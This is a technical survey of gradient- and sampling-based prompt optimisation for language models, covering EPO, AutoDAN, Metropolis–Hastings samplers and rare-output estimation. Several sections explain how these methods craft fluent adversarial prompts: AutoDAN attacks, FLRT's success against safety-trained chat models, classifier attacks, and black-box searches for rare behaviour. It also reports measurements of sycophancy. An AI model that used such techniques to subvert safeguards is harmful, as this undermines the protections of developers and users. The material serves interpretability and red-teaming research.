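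5. Every 30 rounds, pick a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that is best under it, and rebuild the population from that prompt.
6. Stop after 300 rounds.

With one slot and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG. The full run evaluates 76,800 children and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card. Step 5 includes restarts because both EPO and GCG often reach a point where no single replacement helps. A restart loses most of the population's progress, but ten rounds later the prompts are typically much better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

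Step 2 has the problem that ARCA's exact term was meant to solve. A gradient through the embeddings estimates how a candidate would affect the predictability of later tokens, but not how predictable the candidate itself is. A program can recover this missing information by also using the one-hot table as the cross-entropy target, since the derivative then includes each token's log-probability. Thompson and colleagues accept that handling fluency separately from the gradient would probably be more reliable, but they did not want another setting to tune.

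### The frontier for "dog"

EPO returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt found is both more fluent and higher-scoring. The table shows the frontier from two runs that searched for prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict "dog". The search rejected any prompt that contained "dog". The score is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive score means that "dog" is the most likely next token. The last column converts the score into the probability of "dog" divided by that of the most likely other token.

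| Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) | Logit difference | Probability relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | 0.2 |
| 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 26 |
| 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 | 36 |
| 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | 97 |
| 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 | 101 |

The early steps raise the score with only small increases in cross-entropy. Changing the last word of the first prompt from "a" to "your" is enough to make "dog" the top prediction, and adds 0.23 nats per token. Going from a perplexity of 94 to 208 raises the score by 2.11 and adds 0.79 nats. After that, the score rises much less for each added nat. The step from 341 to 6,718 raises it by 0.98 and adds nearly 3 nats, and the last step raises it by 0.05 and adds just over 1.

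Thompson and colleagues treat a 12-token prompt as within the range of real text if its cross-entropy is below 6. The search reached a score of 3.59 within that range, and allowing less likely prompts added only another 1.03. Results for the other two target words were similar. For "grand", the score was 4.23 at a perplexity of 211 and 4.87 at 1,481. The prompts within the range still read oddly. For example, the one with a perplexity of 208 is "canine not running is shown by 1. >The".

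The seven prompts also belong to only two families. The three most fluent are variations on a sentence that begins "animaux can range from", and the other four begin with "canine". Changing λ adjusts the wording within a family, but which families appear seems to depend largely on where the search starts.

### How much the starting point matters

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, with different random starts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contains one of them. Many unrelated prompts also produce activations below 5. A researcher who did one run and got 2.4 could easily reach the wrong conclusion about what the neuron does.

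The good runs gave prompts that would be hard to find any other way. They included misspellings such as "exmaple" and redundant phrases such as "ie for example". At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units above the highest found in 500 million tokens of real text.

That advantage did not hold in a broader test. The researchers picked 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers and looked for text that aligned with them. With no limit on how unlikely its prompts could be, EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. When the researchers counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. A scan takes far more compute than EPO for a single feature, but one scan can cover thousands of features. The result weakens the claim that gradient search still beats ordinary text when its prompts must be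 fluent, at least for arbitrary directions.

Thompson and colleagues say that EPO also fails to produce fluent text if its settings are poorly chosen, and that they did not search systematically for good ones. In their rough experience, a shorter shortlist makes the search converge faster but produces much less fluent prompts. This may be because the most promising tokens by gradient are rarely the natural ones, and a penalty can favour a fluent candidate only if the shortlist contains one. Later versions of EPO add other ways of changing a prompt, and in *ContextBench* (2025) two of them beat the standard version on most of the SAE latents tested.

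### AutoDAN: using the model's probabilities in the shortlist

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, change how tokens are shortlisted to help make the prompt readable. They argue that optimising a fixed-length prompt often fails to produce readable text, because changing an early word can change the meaning of the whole sentence and a shortlist based only on gradients often leaves out every readable token. Their method, the gradient-based AutoDAN from the BEAST comparison, writes a prompt from left to right and chooses each new token as follows.

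1. Put a provisional token at the end of the prompt and compute the gradient of the target output's log-probability with respect to that token's one-hot row. Rank every token v in the vocabulary by w₁ × gradient(v) + log p(v | text so far), and shortlist the highest.
2. Compute w₂ × log p(target | prompt ending in v) + log p(v | text so far) exactly for each token on the shortlist.
3. Apply softmax to these totals, with a temperature that controls how strongly it favours the best one, and draw a token.
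4. Repeat with the new token as the provisional one until the top candidate settles. Then fix the token and go on to the next position.

Adding log-probabilities makes the balance between the two aims depend on the context. After "the", two candidates might have probabilities of 4% and 2%, a difference of only 0.69 nats, so a modest advantage in the target term decides between them. Partway through the word "lighthouse", the token that completes it might have a probability of 99% and the next candidate 0.01%. That gap is 9.2 nats, so the search will nearly always finish the word. Zhu and colleagues present this as a strength of their method. Any objective that adds log-probabilities behaves the same way, including EPO's, but AutoDAN applies the balance both when it shortlists candidates and when it scores them.

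Like BEAST, AutoDAN works from left to right and never changes a token it has fixed. But it considers the whole vocabulary at each position, so a large enough gradient can bring in a token that BEAST would almost never draw. It makes its final choice at random using totals that include the score, whereas BEAST draws tokens first and scores them afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues also ran GCG with perplexity penalties of various weights. They report that it could not produce prompts that were both readable and effective, whereas AutoDAN's prompts tended to be both. This is evidence against relying on a penalty with a gradient-only shortlist, but AutoDAN changes both the shortlist and the order in which the prompt is written, so the comparison does not show which change made the difference.

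The same rule can be used for other tasks. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* also ran AutoDAN on an image-matching task, where the goal was to find prompts that generate images close to the originals. The score came from CLIP, which compares images with text but does not predict tokens, so the log-probabilities came from GPT-2. AutoDAN and the other optimisers in the study worked directly on the CLIP score and were good at raising it, but fluent prompts from an ordinary image captioner often generated images closer to the originals.

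### Steering a chat model's persona

EPO is still in use. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used it to look for short prompts that make chat models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever opinion a user states. They computed a direction v by subtracting a model's average activation on other examples from its average on sycophantic ones. The score of a prompt t was −⟨e(t), v⟩ / ‖e(t)‖, where e(t) is the activation at the last token in a chosen layer. A high score means the activation points away from sycophancy. They ran EPO for 1,000 rounds with 100 slots and eight-token prompts, and evaluated each candidate with a changing batch of training questions so that the prompt would work in varied contexts.

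The test offered the model two answers, one of them sycophantic, so a model with no preference would score 50%. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the sycophantic answer 72% of the time with no added prompt and 50% of the time with a prompt from EPO. The rate fell from 86% to 51% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 82% to 63% for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers also ran the procedure on tests of false beliefs and short-term reward seeking. Across all nine combinations of test and model, the average rate of undesirable answers fell from 62.4% to 45.8%. ProTeGi, a method in which GPT-4o criticises and rewrites the prompt in plain language, reduced the average almost as far, to 47.4%, without using gradients.

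Saini and colleagues also replaced the gradient-ranked substitutions with random ones. The average rose to 57.7%, and the result was worse in all nine cases. Ranking by gradient is clearly better than choosing tokens at random. The experiment did not include tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so it does not show whether ranking by gradient produces better candidates than a language model does.

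Some of the improvement on sycophancy may also have come from a stray "b" in some of the prompts. The "b" probably made the model more likely to answer "(B)" whatever the question. Because the sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", this would have improved the score without making the model less sycophantic.

The penalty did not make the prompts readable. The strongest were often fragments in several languages, and Saini and colleagues say they use cross-entropy to measure distance from the model's training text, not readability. Starting from a natural sentence produced more readable prompts. One search began with "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence", which gave an error rate of 72%, and ended with "Let's examine the process step by step", which gave 59%. The starting sentence seems to have made the prompt more fluent than the penalty alone did, though not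 every search that began this way ended with such a readable prompt.

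## The case for sampling prompts with known probabilities

BEAST and EPO both end with the best prompts they happened to find. From a winning prompt alone, a researcher can't tell whether the model would write something like it once in a thousand attempts or once in a trillion, or whether another run would have ended somewhere quite different. Some researchers therefore want a search to draw samples from a distribution that they have specified beforehand. The usual choice is

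π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability the language model gives to the prompt x, s(x) is its score, and β sets how much the score counts. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Statisticians call π a tilted distribution. At β = 0 it is the model's own distribution, and as β grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring prompts.

The logarithm of π is βs(x) minus the surprisal of x, plus a constant. The most probable prompt under π is therefore the optimal prompt under a fluency penalty of weight λ = 1/β on total surprisal. (For a 12-token prompt, β = 2 corresponds to a weight of 6 on cross-entropy.) But a sampler also returns the other prompts, each in proportion to its probability under π. For the five candidate tokens in the earlier example, the proportions are as follows.

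| Token | Score | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 50% | 41% | 26% | 0.03% |
| Second | 0.4 | 30% | 33% | 29% | 0.07% |
| Third | 0.3 | 15% | 15% | 12% | 0.02% |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 4.9% | 9.8% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 17% | 99.7% |
| Average score | | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 2.99 |

No penalty weight selected the fourth token, but a sampler at β = 2 returns it about one time in six. The tradeoff is also efficient, because π has the smallest KL divergence from the model's own distribution of all distributions with the same average score. The searcher still has to choose β, and the results can be sensitive to that choice. Raising β from 2 to 5 takes the fifth token from 17% of the samples to nearly all of them.

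### Metropolis–Hastings

Computing π exactly would mean dividing by a sum over every possible prompt. Metropolis–Hastings avoids this because it uses only ratios of probabilities, in which the sum cancels. It starts from some prompt x and repeats two steps.

1. Draw a changed prompt x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′ | x).
2. Move to x′ with probability min(1, r), where r = [π(x′) q(x | x′)] / [π(x) q(x′ | x)]. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

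The q terms correct for uneven proposals. If q proposes moving from x to x′ ten times as often as moving back, x′ would appear too often without a correction, so the rule divides r by ten. Once the samples follow π, moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves from x′ to x, so the samples keep following π. Samples from any starting prompt will eventually follow π, as long as the proposals can lead from any prompt to any other and don't trap the sampler in a fixed cycle.

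How much of r a searcher has to compute depends on the proposal. Suppose the prompt has a fixed length of n tokens. The sampler picks a random position, keeps the text a before it, and redraws everything after it from the model, so that b becomes b′. The model's probability for the old prompt is p(a) p(b | a), and the proposal's probability is (1/n) p(b′ | a). Substituting these gives

r = [p(a) p(b′ | a) exp(βs(x′)) · p(b | a)] / [p(a) p(b | a) exp(βs(x)) · p(b′ | a)] = exp(β[s(x′) − s(x)]).

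Every language-model term cancels in the acceptance rule. Fluency doesn't appear there because draws from the model already favor fluent prompts. The sampler always accepts a candidate with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score. With β = 2, it accepts a fall from 1.0 to 0.4 with probability e^−1.2, or about 30%.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) derive this for texts of varying length, where r keeps an extra factor of the old length divided by the new one. They point out that such a sampler needs only the model's completions, not its weights or probabilities, so researchers can use it on a commercial model if the service will continue a given text.

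Redrawing a whole suffix also discards whatever in it was working. The alternative is to redraw one token, u, from its left context and keep the text b that follows. The old prompt's probability is now p(a) p(u | a) p(b | a, u), and the sampler proposes the new token v with probability p(v | a). This time,

r = exp(β[s(x′) − s(x)]) × p(b | a, v) / p(b | a, u).

The probabilities of u and v cancel, but the acceptance ratio still includes the change in the probability of the text that follows. Suppose the new token raises βs by 2 and makes the later text 5 nats less likely. The sampler accepts it with probability e^(2−5) = e^−3, or about 5%, whereas a search that looked only at the score would always keep it. Proposals based on left context are prone to clash with later text in this way, and Metropolis–Hastings accounts for this without an extra penalty term.

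### Attacks on text classifiers

In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used this approach to edit sentences until a classifier mislabelled them. Their method, MHA, targets LM(x) · C(ỹ | x), the language model's probability for the sentence times the classifier's probability for a wrong label ỹ. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and log C as the score.

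MHA goes through the sentence word by word and proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a word. For a replacement, a forward language model scores every word in the vocabulary given the text before the position, and a backward model does the same given the text after it. MHA multiplies the two scores, keeps the top 30 words, runs the classifier on each, and draws one in proportion to the target distribution. An insertion adds a random word and then replaces it the same way. The backward model filters out most words that would clash with the later text, leaving fewer for the acceptance step to reject.

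Because the sampler draws words in proportion to the target, the acceptance rule has little to correct. By the paper's formulas, r for a replacement is exactly 1 if the old word is also among the 30 candidates. If it isn't, r is 0, because the sampler could never propose the reverse move.

A second version also uses gradients. It multiplies each word's rating by the cosine similarity between the classifier's gradient and the change in embedding from the swap, and it allows only replacements. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a genetic attack that swaps words for near neighbours and filters the results with a language model. They tested the attacks on small classifiers for movie reviews (IMDB) and for whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

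| Task and method | Success | Classifier calls | Perplexity | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 | – |
| IMDB, MHA | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 | 17.9% |
| IMDB, MHA with gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 375 | 34.4% |
| SNLI, genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 | – |
| SNLI, MHA | 86.6% | 682 | 359 | 9.7% |
| SNLI, MHA with gradients | 88.6% | 525 | 332 | 13.3% |

Adding gradients to MHA nearly halved the number of classifier calls on IMDB and gave the lowest perplexity on both tasks. Three volunteers, however, ranked its output the least fluent on average. On 20 SNLI examples ranked from 1 (most fluent) to 3, plain MHA averaged 1.80, the genetic attack 1.93 and MHA with gradients 2.03. The sample is small, but the result is another reason not to equate perplexity with fluency.

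In some of the SNLI successes, the classifier labels the altered sentence correctly. In one example, the premise is that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and MHA changes "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The classifier switches from "entailment" to "neutral", which is correct for the new sentence. The target distribution has no term for preserving meaning, so nothing discouraged the change.

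MHA also stops as soon as the label changes and makes at most 200 proposals. Its outputs are therefore not samples from π, and their probabilities are unknown. In effect, Zhang and colleagues used Metropolis–Hastings as an optimiser that balances fluency against score.

*R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) goes further and leaves the proposal terms out of the acceptance rule. It masks three neighbouring words, uses BERT (a model that reads the text on both sides of a gap) to suggest replacements, and favours words that keep the sentence close to its original meaning. It then accepts the new sentence with probability min(1, exp(C(new) − C(old))), where C is a "critique score". C subtracts points if the perplexity exceeds the original's, if the measured similarity to the original falls below 0.95, or if the classifier still gives the right label. Doubling the original's perplexity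 subtracts five points, so a change that did only that would have a 0.7% chance of acceptance. Every ten steps, R&R also undoes any edits that aren't needed for the misclassification.

Without the proposal terms, the output favours words to which BERT assigns high probability, by an amount nobody has calculated. This hardly matters to someone who wants one fluent example, and may even help. Keeping the random acceptance rule matters more, because it lets the search make changes that don't affect the classifier immediately but work in combination with later ones. Against BERT classifiers on five datasets, R&R's success rate averaged 16.2 percentage points higher than that of CLARE, an earlier attack that also uses a language model to propose changes. R&R's log-perplexity was lower than CLARE's on some datasets and slightly higher on others.

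### Sampling questions that fit an answer

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, apply Metropolis–Hastings to prompts for a language model. Given an answer a, they look for questions q that would lead to it. Bayes' rule gives

P(q | a) ∝ P(q) · P(a | q),

which is the tilted distribution again, with log P(a | q) as the score and β = 1. GCG's objective leaves out P(q), which they blame for its gibberish.

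The sampler built by Nando Tezoh and colleagues replaces one or two tokens in 60% of its proposals, inserts a token in 20% and deletes one in 20%. It predicts new tokens either from the left context or with a reverse model, a Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on question–answer pairs with the token order reversed. The reverse model conditions on the answer and the later part of the question, so its suggestions fit what follows but may clash with what comes before. It also writes the complete question from which each run starts, because a sampler starting from random tokens would need many steps to reach ordinary text.

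The researchers compared the sampler with GCG, with GCG plus a log P(q) term, and with a method that optimises embeddings, on 371 questions that people had typed into a search engine. GCG's prompts made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but were unreadable. The sampler's questions made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did, and were the closest to the real questions in log P(q). A language model acting as judge rated the sampler's question the most plausible of the four in 329 cases.

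However, the competing methods in that comparison had started from random tokens. When they started from the reverse model's question instead, GCG with the log P(q) term nearly matched the sampler on both measures. Much of the sampler's advantage evidently came from its starting point. EPO runs also became more readable when they began with a natural sentence, which is consistent with this explanation.

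The samples also show that at β = 1, a sampled question may not lead the model to the intended answer. For the answer "Roger Federer", the sampler returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which does lead the model to Federer. But two of the four sampled questions that the paper shows alongside the baselines' prompts led to a different answer. A question for Sebastian Vettel produced Lewis Hamilton, and one for the Triple Entente produced France. A question may contain tens of nats of surprisal and a two-word answer only a few, so the answer has limited influence on which questions the sampler keeps. Raising β would increase that influence, but the target distribution would no longer be the Bayesian posterior.

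### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Correct probabilities are most useful to someone who wants to know how often a model does something rare. The simplest estimate is to sample from the model and count, but an event with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear. Importance sampling draws from π instead, where the event is common, and gives each draw the weight

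w(x) = p(x) / π(x) = Z · exp(−βs(x)),

where Z is the sum that Metropolis–Hastings managed to avoid. The weighted share of draws that show the event is an estimate of its probability under p.

The model produces the fifth token from the earlier example 0.1% of the time. At β = 2, π produces it 17.4% of the time, so a searcher sees it about once in six draws instead of once in a thousand. Z is 2.317, so the token's weight is 2.317 × e^−6 = 0.00574, and multiplying 17.4% by this weight gives back 0.1%. This correction works only if the draws follow π, so R&R's outputs would be useless for recovering the model's probabilities, however good they are as attacks.

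In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on small transformers, with inputs drawn from a formally specified distribution. They compared importance sampling with methods that fit a distribution to the model's logits and extrapolate into the tail. Importance sampling did better, and both beat counting how often the output appears in random samples. They also argue that training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output generalises adversarial training, in which developers train on the bad inputs a search has found.

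*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It also explains why one of the extrapolation methods can give biased estimates. That method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs to create artificial samples. This is valid only if the parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

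Dorman and colleagues estimated the probabilities of whole completions. They gave a fixed opening about a rhinoceros in a forest to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. One of their scores was the automated readability index, which uses the lengths of a text's words and sentences to estimate the reading age it requires. They wanted to know how often the model writes something very hard to read.

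Their sampler redraws suffixes of 100-token completions. They ran it separately towards hard and easy text, raising the strength of the tilt in ten stages of 40,000 steps each. They discarded the first tenth of each run and every setting at which parallel runs disagreed too much. They then used a standard procedure from computational chemistry to solve for the unknown Z of every stage together and combine all the samples, including 200,000 direct ones, into a single distribution.

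Using about 400 million generated tokens, roughly as many as direct sampling, the method measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. It also produced the rare texts themselves. The hardest to read were often strings of repeated syllables, such as "Trurururu", which a person would never write but to which the model gave a high probability. Sampling with correct probabilities thus guarantees text that is likely under the model, but a small model can assign high probability to some strange text.

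Dorman and colleagues warn that the method needs a score that changes gradually. If nearly every text scores zero, tilting by the score doesn't guide the sampler until it happens to find a text with a nonzero score. They suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the behaviour instead.

### Probabilities under which distribution?

An estimate of this kind is only as relevant as the distribution p it is based on. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts cause rare behaviour in models that return only text. Its method, RareTrap, draws a vector of random numbers and converts it into a prompt by a fixed rule. The rule multiplies the vector by a random matrix and, at each position, picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the result. The resulting prompts are strings of characters from many scripts.

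RareTrap uses a series of rising thresholds instead of an exponential tilt. Suppose the behaviour is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap measures the responses to 1,000 prompts, finds the length that the longest 10% reach, and runs Metropolis–Hastings from the 100 prompts that produced them to get 1,000 new prompts whose responses also reach that length. It then sets a higher threshold in the same way. If two rounds each keep 10% of the prompts, and 200 of the 1,000 prompts at the next level produce at least 20,000 tokens, the estimated probability of the behaviour is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

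In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) changed only the rule that turns random numbers into prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which has learned from real writing how to turn random noise into text, so the prompts were mostly short English requests. The table shows the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response for seven of their ten target models.

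| Model | Random mapping | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 0.21% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.6% | at most 0.001% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |

The two mappings often give estimates that differ by an order of magnitude, in either direction. With random mapping, GPT-5.4 appears about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce an extremely long response, but with the diffusion model the two appear about equally likely. Chance explains some of the gaps, since each random-mapping figure comes from one published run and the smallest estimates rest on few distinct prompts. But for seven of the ten models, three runs with the diffusion model agreed within a factor of 1.5, a much smaller gap than most of those between the two mappings.

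Both columns could be correct, because they measure different things, but neither gives the rate for real users. Al-Lawati and colleagues say that their diffusion model writes generic text rather than typical user requests, so their estimates don't describe real traffic. The same caution applies to a tilted distribution built on any language model, because p describes what the model would write unprompted, which may be a poor guide to what people type.

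### Slow mixing

The main objection to Metropolis–Hastings is that it is only guaranteed to sample from π in the long run, which may take far too many steps. For example, EPO's prompts for "dog" fell into two families. A sampler that changes one token at a time would have to pass through mixtures of the two to get from one to the other. If the best of those mixtures is 20 nats less probable under π than the prompts on either side, crossing takes roughly e²⁰ (about 485 million) attempts. Until then, someone looking at the samples would think there was only one family.

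Redrawing a long suffix can move the sampler directly to the other family, but this becomes unlikely once the current prompt scores high. If only one fresh draft in a million scores as well as the current prompt and β is large, the sampler rejects nearly every draft and has no advantage over best-of-N sampling.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) warns that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially, especially for long texts. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) calls a direct implementation for language models infeasible, partly for this reason and partly because every proposal requires regenerating a long piece of text.

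Karan and Du address this by building the text in blocks. The sampler generates one block, runs some Metropolis–Hastings steps on it, adds the next block, runs more steps on everything so far, and repeats this until the text is complete. Each stage therefore starts from text that already fits the target distribution reasonably well. They used this method to sample from p(x) raised to a power, which favours text that the model already rates as probable. The resulting answers to mathematics problems were nearly as accurate as those from a model trained with reinforcement learning. In a prompt search, the method would rely on the scores of partial prompts, as BEAST does.

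A better choice of where to redraw may also help. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, sample text that must obey a grammar, such as valid test files for a database program. Only 2 of 500 ordinary samples from Llama 3.1 8B were valid. Their sampler proposes only valid text and can redraw from a random position, from a position where the model is uncertain, or from the beginning. They conclude that simple proposals are easy to implement but can mix slowly, and that none is best in every setting.

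Short runs also have a partial guarantee. Karan and colleagues prove that when a sampler is restricted to acceptable texts, no step can increase the KL divergence between the distribution of its current text and the target. This is because a Metropolis–Hastings step leaves the target distribution unchanged, and applying the same random step to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. The same argument applies to π. But it doesn't guarantee any minimum progress per step, so it holds even for a sampler stuck in one family of prompts.

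It is hard to check whether a run has mixed. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that samplers using left-context proposals reached the same average log P(a, q) as samplers using the reverse model, which they take as evidence of good mixing. Both kinds of sampler accepted only about 2% of proposals, which the researchers attribute to starting in a region that was already highly probable. But all the runs started from the reverse model's questions, and equal averages don't show that the runs visited different kinds of question in the right proportions.

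Dorman and colleagues used a more demanding check, comparing their estimates with those from only the first half of each stage. Most estimates barely changed, but some in the tails changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers claim only that their estimates of the rarest probabilities are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. They ran this check on an 8-million-parameter model, with one fixed opening and 400 million generated tokens.

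## The case for combining proposal sources

BEAST almost never tests tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and GCG never tests tokens that its gradient estimate leaves off the shortlist. The gradient estimate doesn't account for how well a token follows the preceding words, so each method should find some candidates that the other misses. Some researchers therefore take candidates from both sources. Others use a model that conditions on more than the preceding text, such as the words after a gap or the output that the prompt should produce.

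### Useful tokens with poor gradients

Cardoso and colleagues looked for good swaps that GCG would miss. They retraced the steps GCG had taken on each of 50 SAE latents and generated 128 new swaps at each step. Half came from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens, and half came from Gemma 2 2B's predictions, limited to the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Many of the model-drawn tokens that raised the activation had good gradient ranks, but others clustered near the bottom of the vocabulary. GCG would never have tested these low-ranked tokens, which were mostly punctuation and formatting.

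The size of that cluster is hard to interpret because the researchers counted improvements without dividing by the number of attempts. A language model proposes commas and line breaks so often that they could account for many improvements even if each one rarely helped. Still, the two methods also failed on different latents in the paper's benchmark. GCG did better in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones.

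Using both sources adds little work compared with relying on the wrong one. Suppose a ten-token prompt needs a particular token in a particular position. If that token is on a 512-token gradient shortlist, a batch of 32 random swaps from the shortlist has a 0.6% chance of making the change. If the model gives the token a 10% probability in that position, 32 model-drawn swaps have a 28% chance. A source that leaves the token out will never make the change, however long it runs. A search that uses each source half the time needs about twice as many rounds as one that uses only the better source, but the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which source is better.

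However, a mixed search loses some of the fluency that comes from using only model-drawn candidates. In the five-token example, once the gradient proposes the fifth token, selection by score will keep it, no matter how many likely tokens are in the same batch. A mixed search therefore still needs a fluency penalty if it has to return readable text.

The gradient-based AutoDAN also uses both kinds of information, but it adds them together, so a token needs a high combined score. Alternating between the sources allows tokens that score well on either one.

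### Insertions, deletions and swaps

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, added more ways to change a prompt. For each new candidate, their search copies a current prompt and makes one of four changes, chosen at random with fixed probabilities:

- delete the token at a random position;
- insert a new token at a random position;
- replace the token at a random position;
- add a new token at the end.

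Whenever a change needs a new token, the search draws k₂ different tokens from a language model's predictions and picks one of them with equal probability. This gives unlikely tokens a better chance than sampling one token directly. In the five-token example with k₂ = 3, the fourth token's chance rises from 4.9% to 10% and the fifth's from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the first token's falls from 50% to 32%. With k₂ = 1, each token's chance equals the probability the model gives it, and with k₂ = 5, every token would have a 20% chance.

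Insertions and deletions help because GCG and the original EPO keep the prompt at a fixed length. Suppose "the lighthouse keeper waved" would score better than "the keeper waved at", and each word is one token. A search limited to swaps has to replace three words and may have to accept "the lighthouse waved at" as an intermediate step. Inserting "lighthouse" and deleting "at" produces the same prompt in two steps, and the text is readable after each one. The inserted token can still clash with the words after it.

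In *FLRT*, a language model proposes all the new tokens, and only the random choice of position comes from GCG. Cardoso and colleagues combined FLRT's moves with EPO's gradient-ranked swaps in the version of EPO they used for their comparison. That version used gradient-ranked swaps half the time, model-drawn swaps 20% of the time, and insertions and deletions 15% of the time each. Thompson and Sklar report high success rates for *FLRT* against safety-trained chat models, but they also changed the search objective, so those rates don't show how much the new moves contributed.

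### How ADAPT alternates between sources

ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues designed for SAE latents, uses the model's predictions to find good starting prompts and then mixes both kinds of swap.

1. Run three separate beam searches, starting from single tokens. In each round, extend the prompts with tokens drawn from the model, putting some at the end and others at a random position in the middle.
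2. Collect the best prompts from any round of each search. They form three groups, which stay separate from here on.
3. For each of 25 further rounds, choose at random between gradient-ranked and model-drawn swaps, with equal probability. Make 32 changed copies of every prompt. If a prompt is still shorter than ten tokens, a model-drawn change inserts a token instead of replacing one.
4. Score each copy by its activation minus a fluency penalty whose weight grows during the run, up to a maximum of 3.
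5. Fill two protected slots in each group with that group's best prompts. Give the remaining slots to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, but don't let any group take more than twice its equal share.
6. After the last round, return the surviving prompt with the highest activation.

Step 6 ignores the penalty. It influences which prompts survive each round, but the final choice among the survivors depends only on activation.

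The insertions in step 1 address BEAST's problem with SAE latents, which is that only the last position counts and each appended token takes it over. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds only to the token "foo". BEAST can keep a high score only by appending another "foo", so the search ends at "foo foo foo". A better prompt might have a single "foo" after words that make the latent respond more strongly. A search can build this prompt by inserting tokens before the final "foo".

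Rounds that draw candidates from a language model take less compute than gradient rounds because they need no backward pass. ADAPT uses the saved compute to keep more prompts, 20 before a model-drawn round and 10 before a gradient round.

The groups and protected slots keep the search from putting all its effort into versions of one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues showed why this matters by running GCG six times on each of 50 mostly difficult latents, three times from a model-written prompt and three times from random tokens. Even runs from the same start ended at different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation in a sample of real text. The model-written start led to a better result 62% of the time. That figure probably overstates the benefit of the model-written start, because the researchers had picked the two starts as the best and worst of six in an earlier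 experiment that included the same latents.

ADAPT beat GCG on 70% of the latents in the paper's benchmark, but Cardoso and colleagues did not test it with its parts removed one at a time, so it is unclear how much the mixture of swaps contributed. The version of EPO in that benchmark also used both kinds of swap, and it lost to GCG more often than it won. The researchers attribute this to EPO's selection rule, which tends to fill the population with minor variations on one prompt. If they are right, a search benefits from a second source of candidates only if it also keeps the varied prompts that source helps it find.

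### Letting another model rewrite the prompt

A single-token change, whatever its source, can't produce a prompt that only works after several words change together. *ContextBench* tests two versions of EPO that occasionally pass the prompt to another language model, which can change many words at once.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o EPO's current prompts, ranked by activation, but no description of the latent. GPT-4o writes grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, along with texts that test different guesses about what those prompts have in common. EPO then adds the new texts to its population and continues as usual.

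EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model. Such models are trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and they generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. Every 15 rounds, the search freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations. To preserve some of the grammar, it also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA then replaces the rest, about 20 tokens in the experiments' 36-token prompts. Because LLaDA uses the frozen words after each gap, its suggestions are less likely to clash with them than proposals based only on the preceding text.

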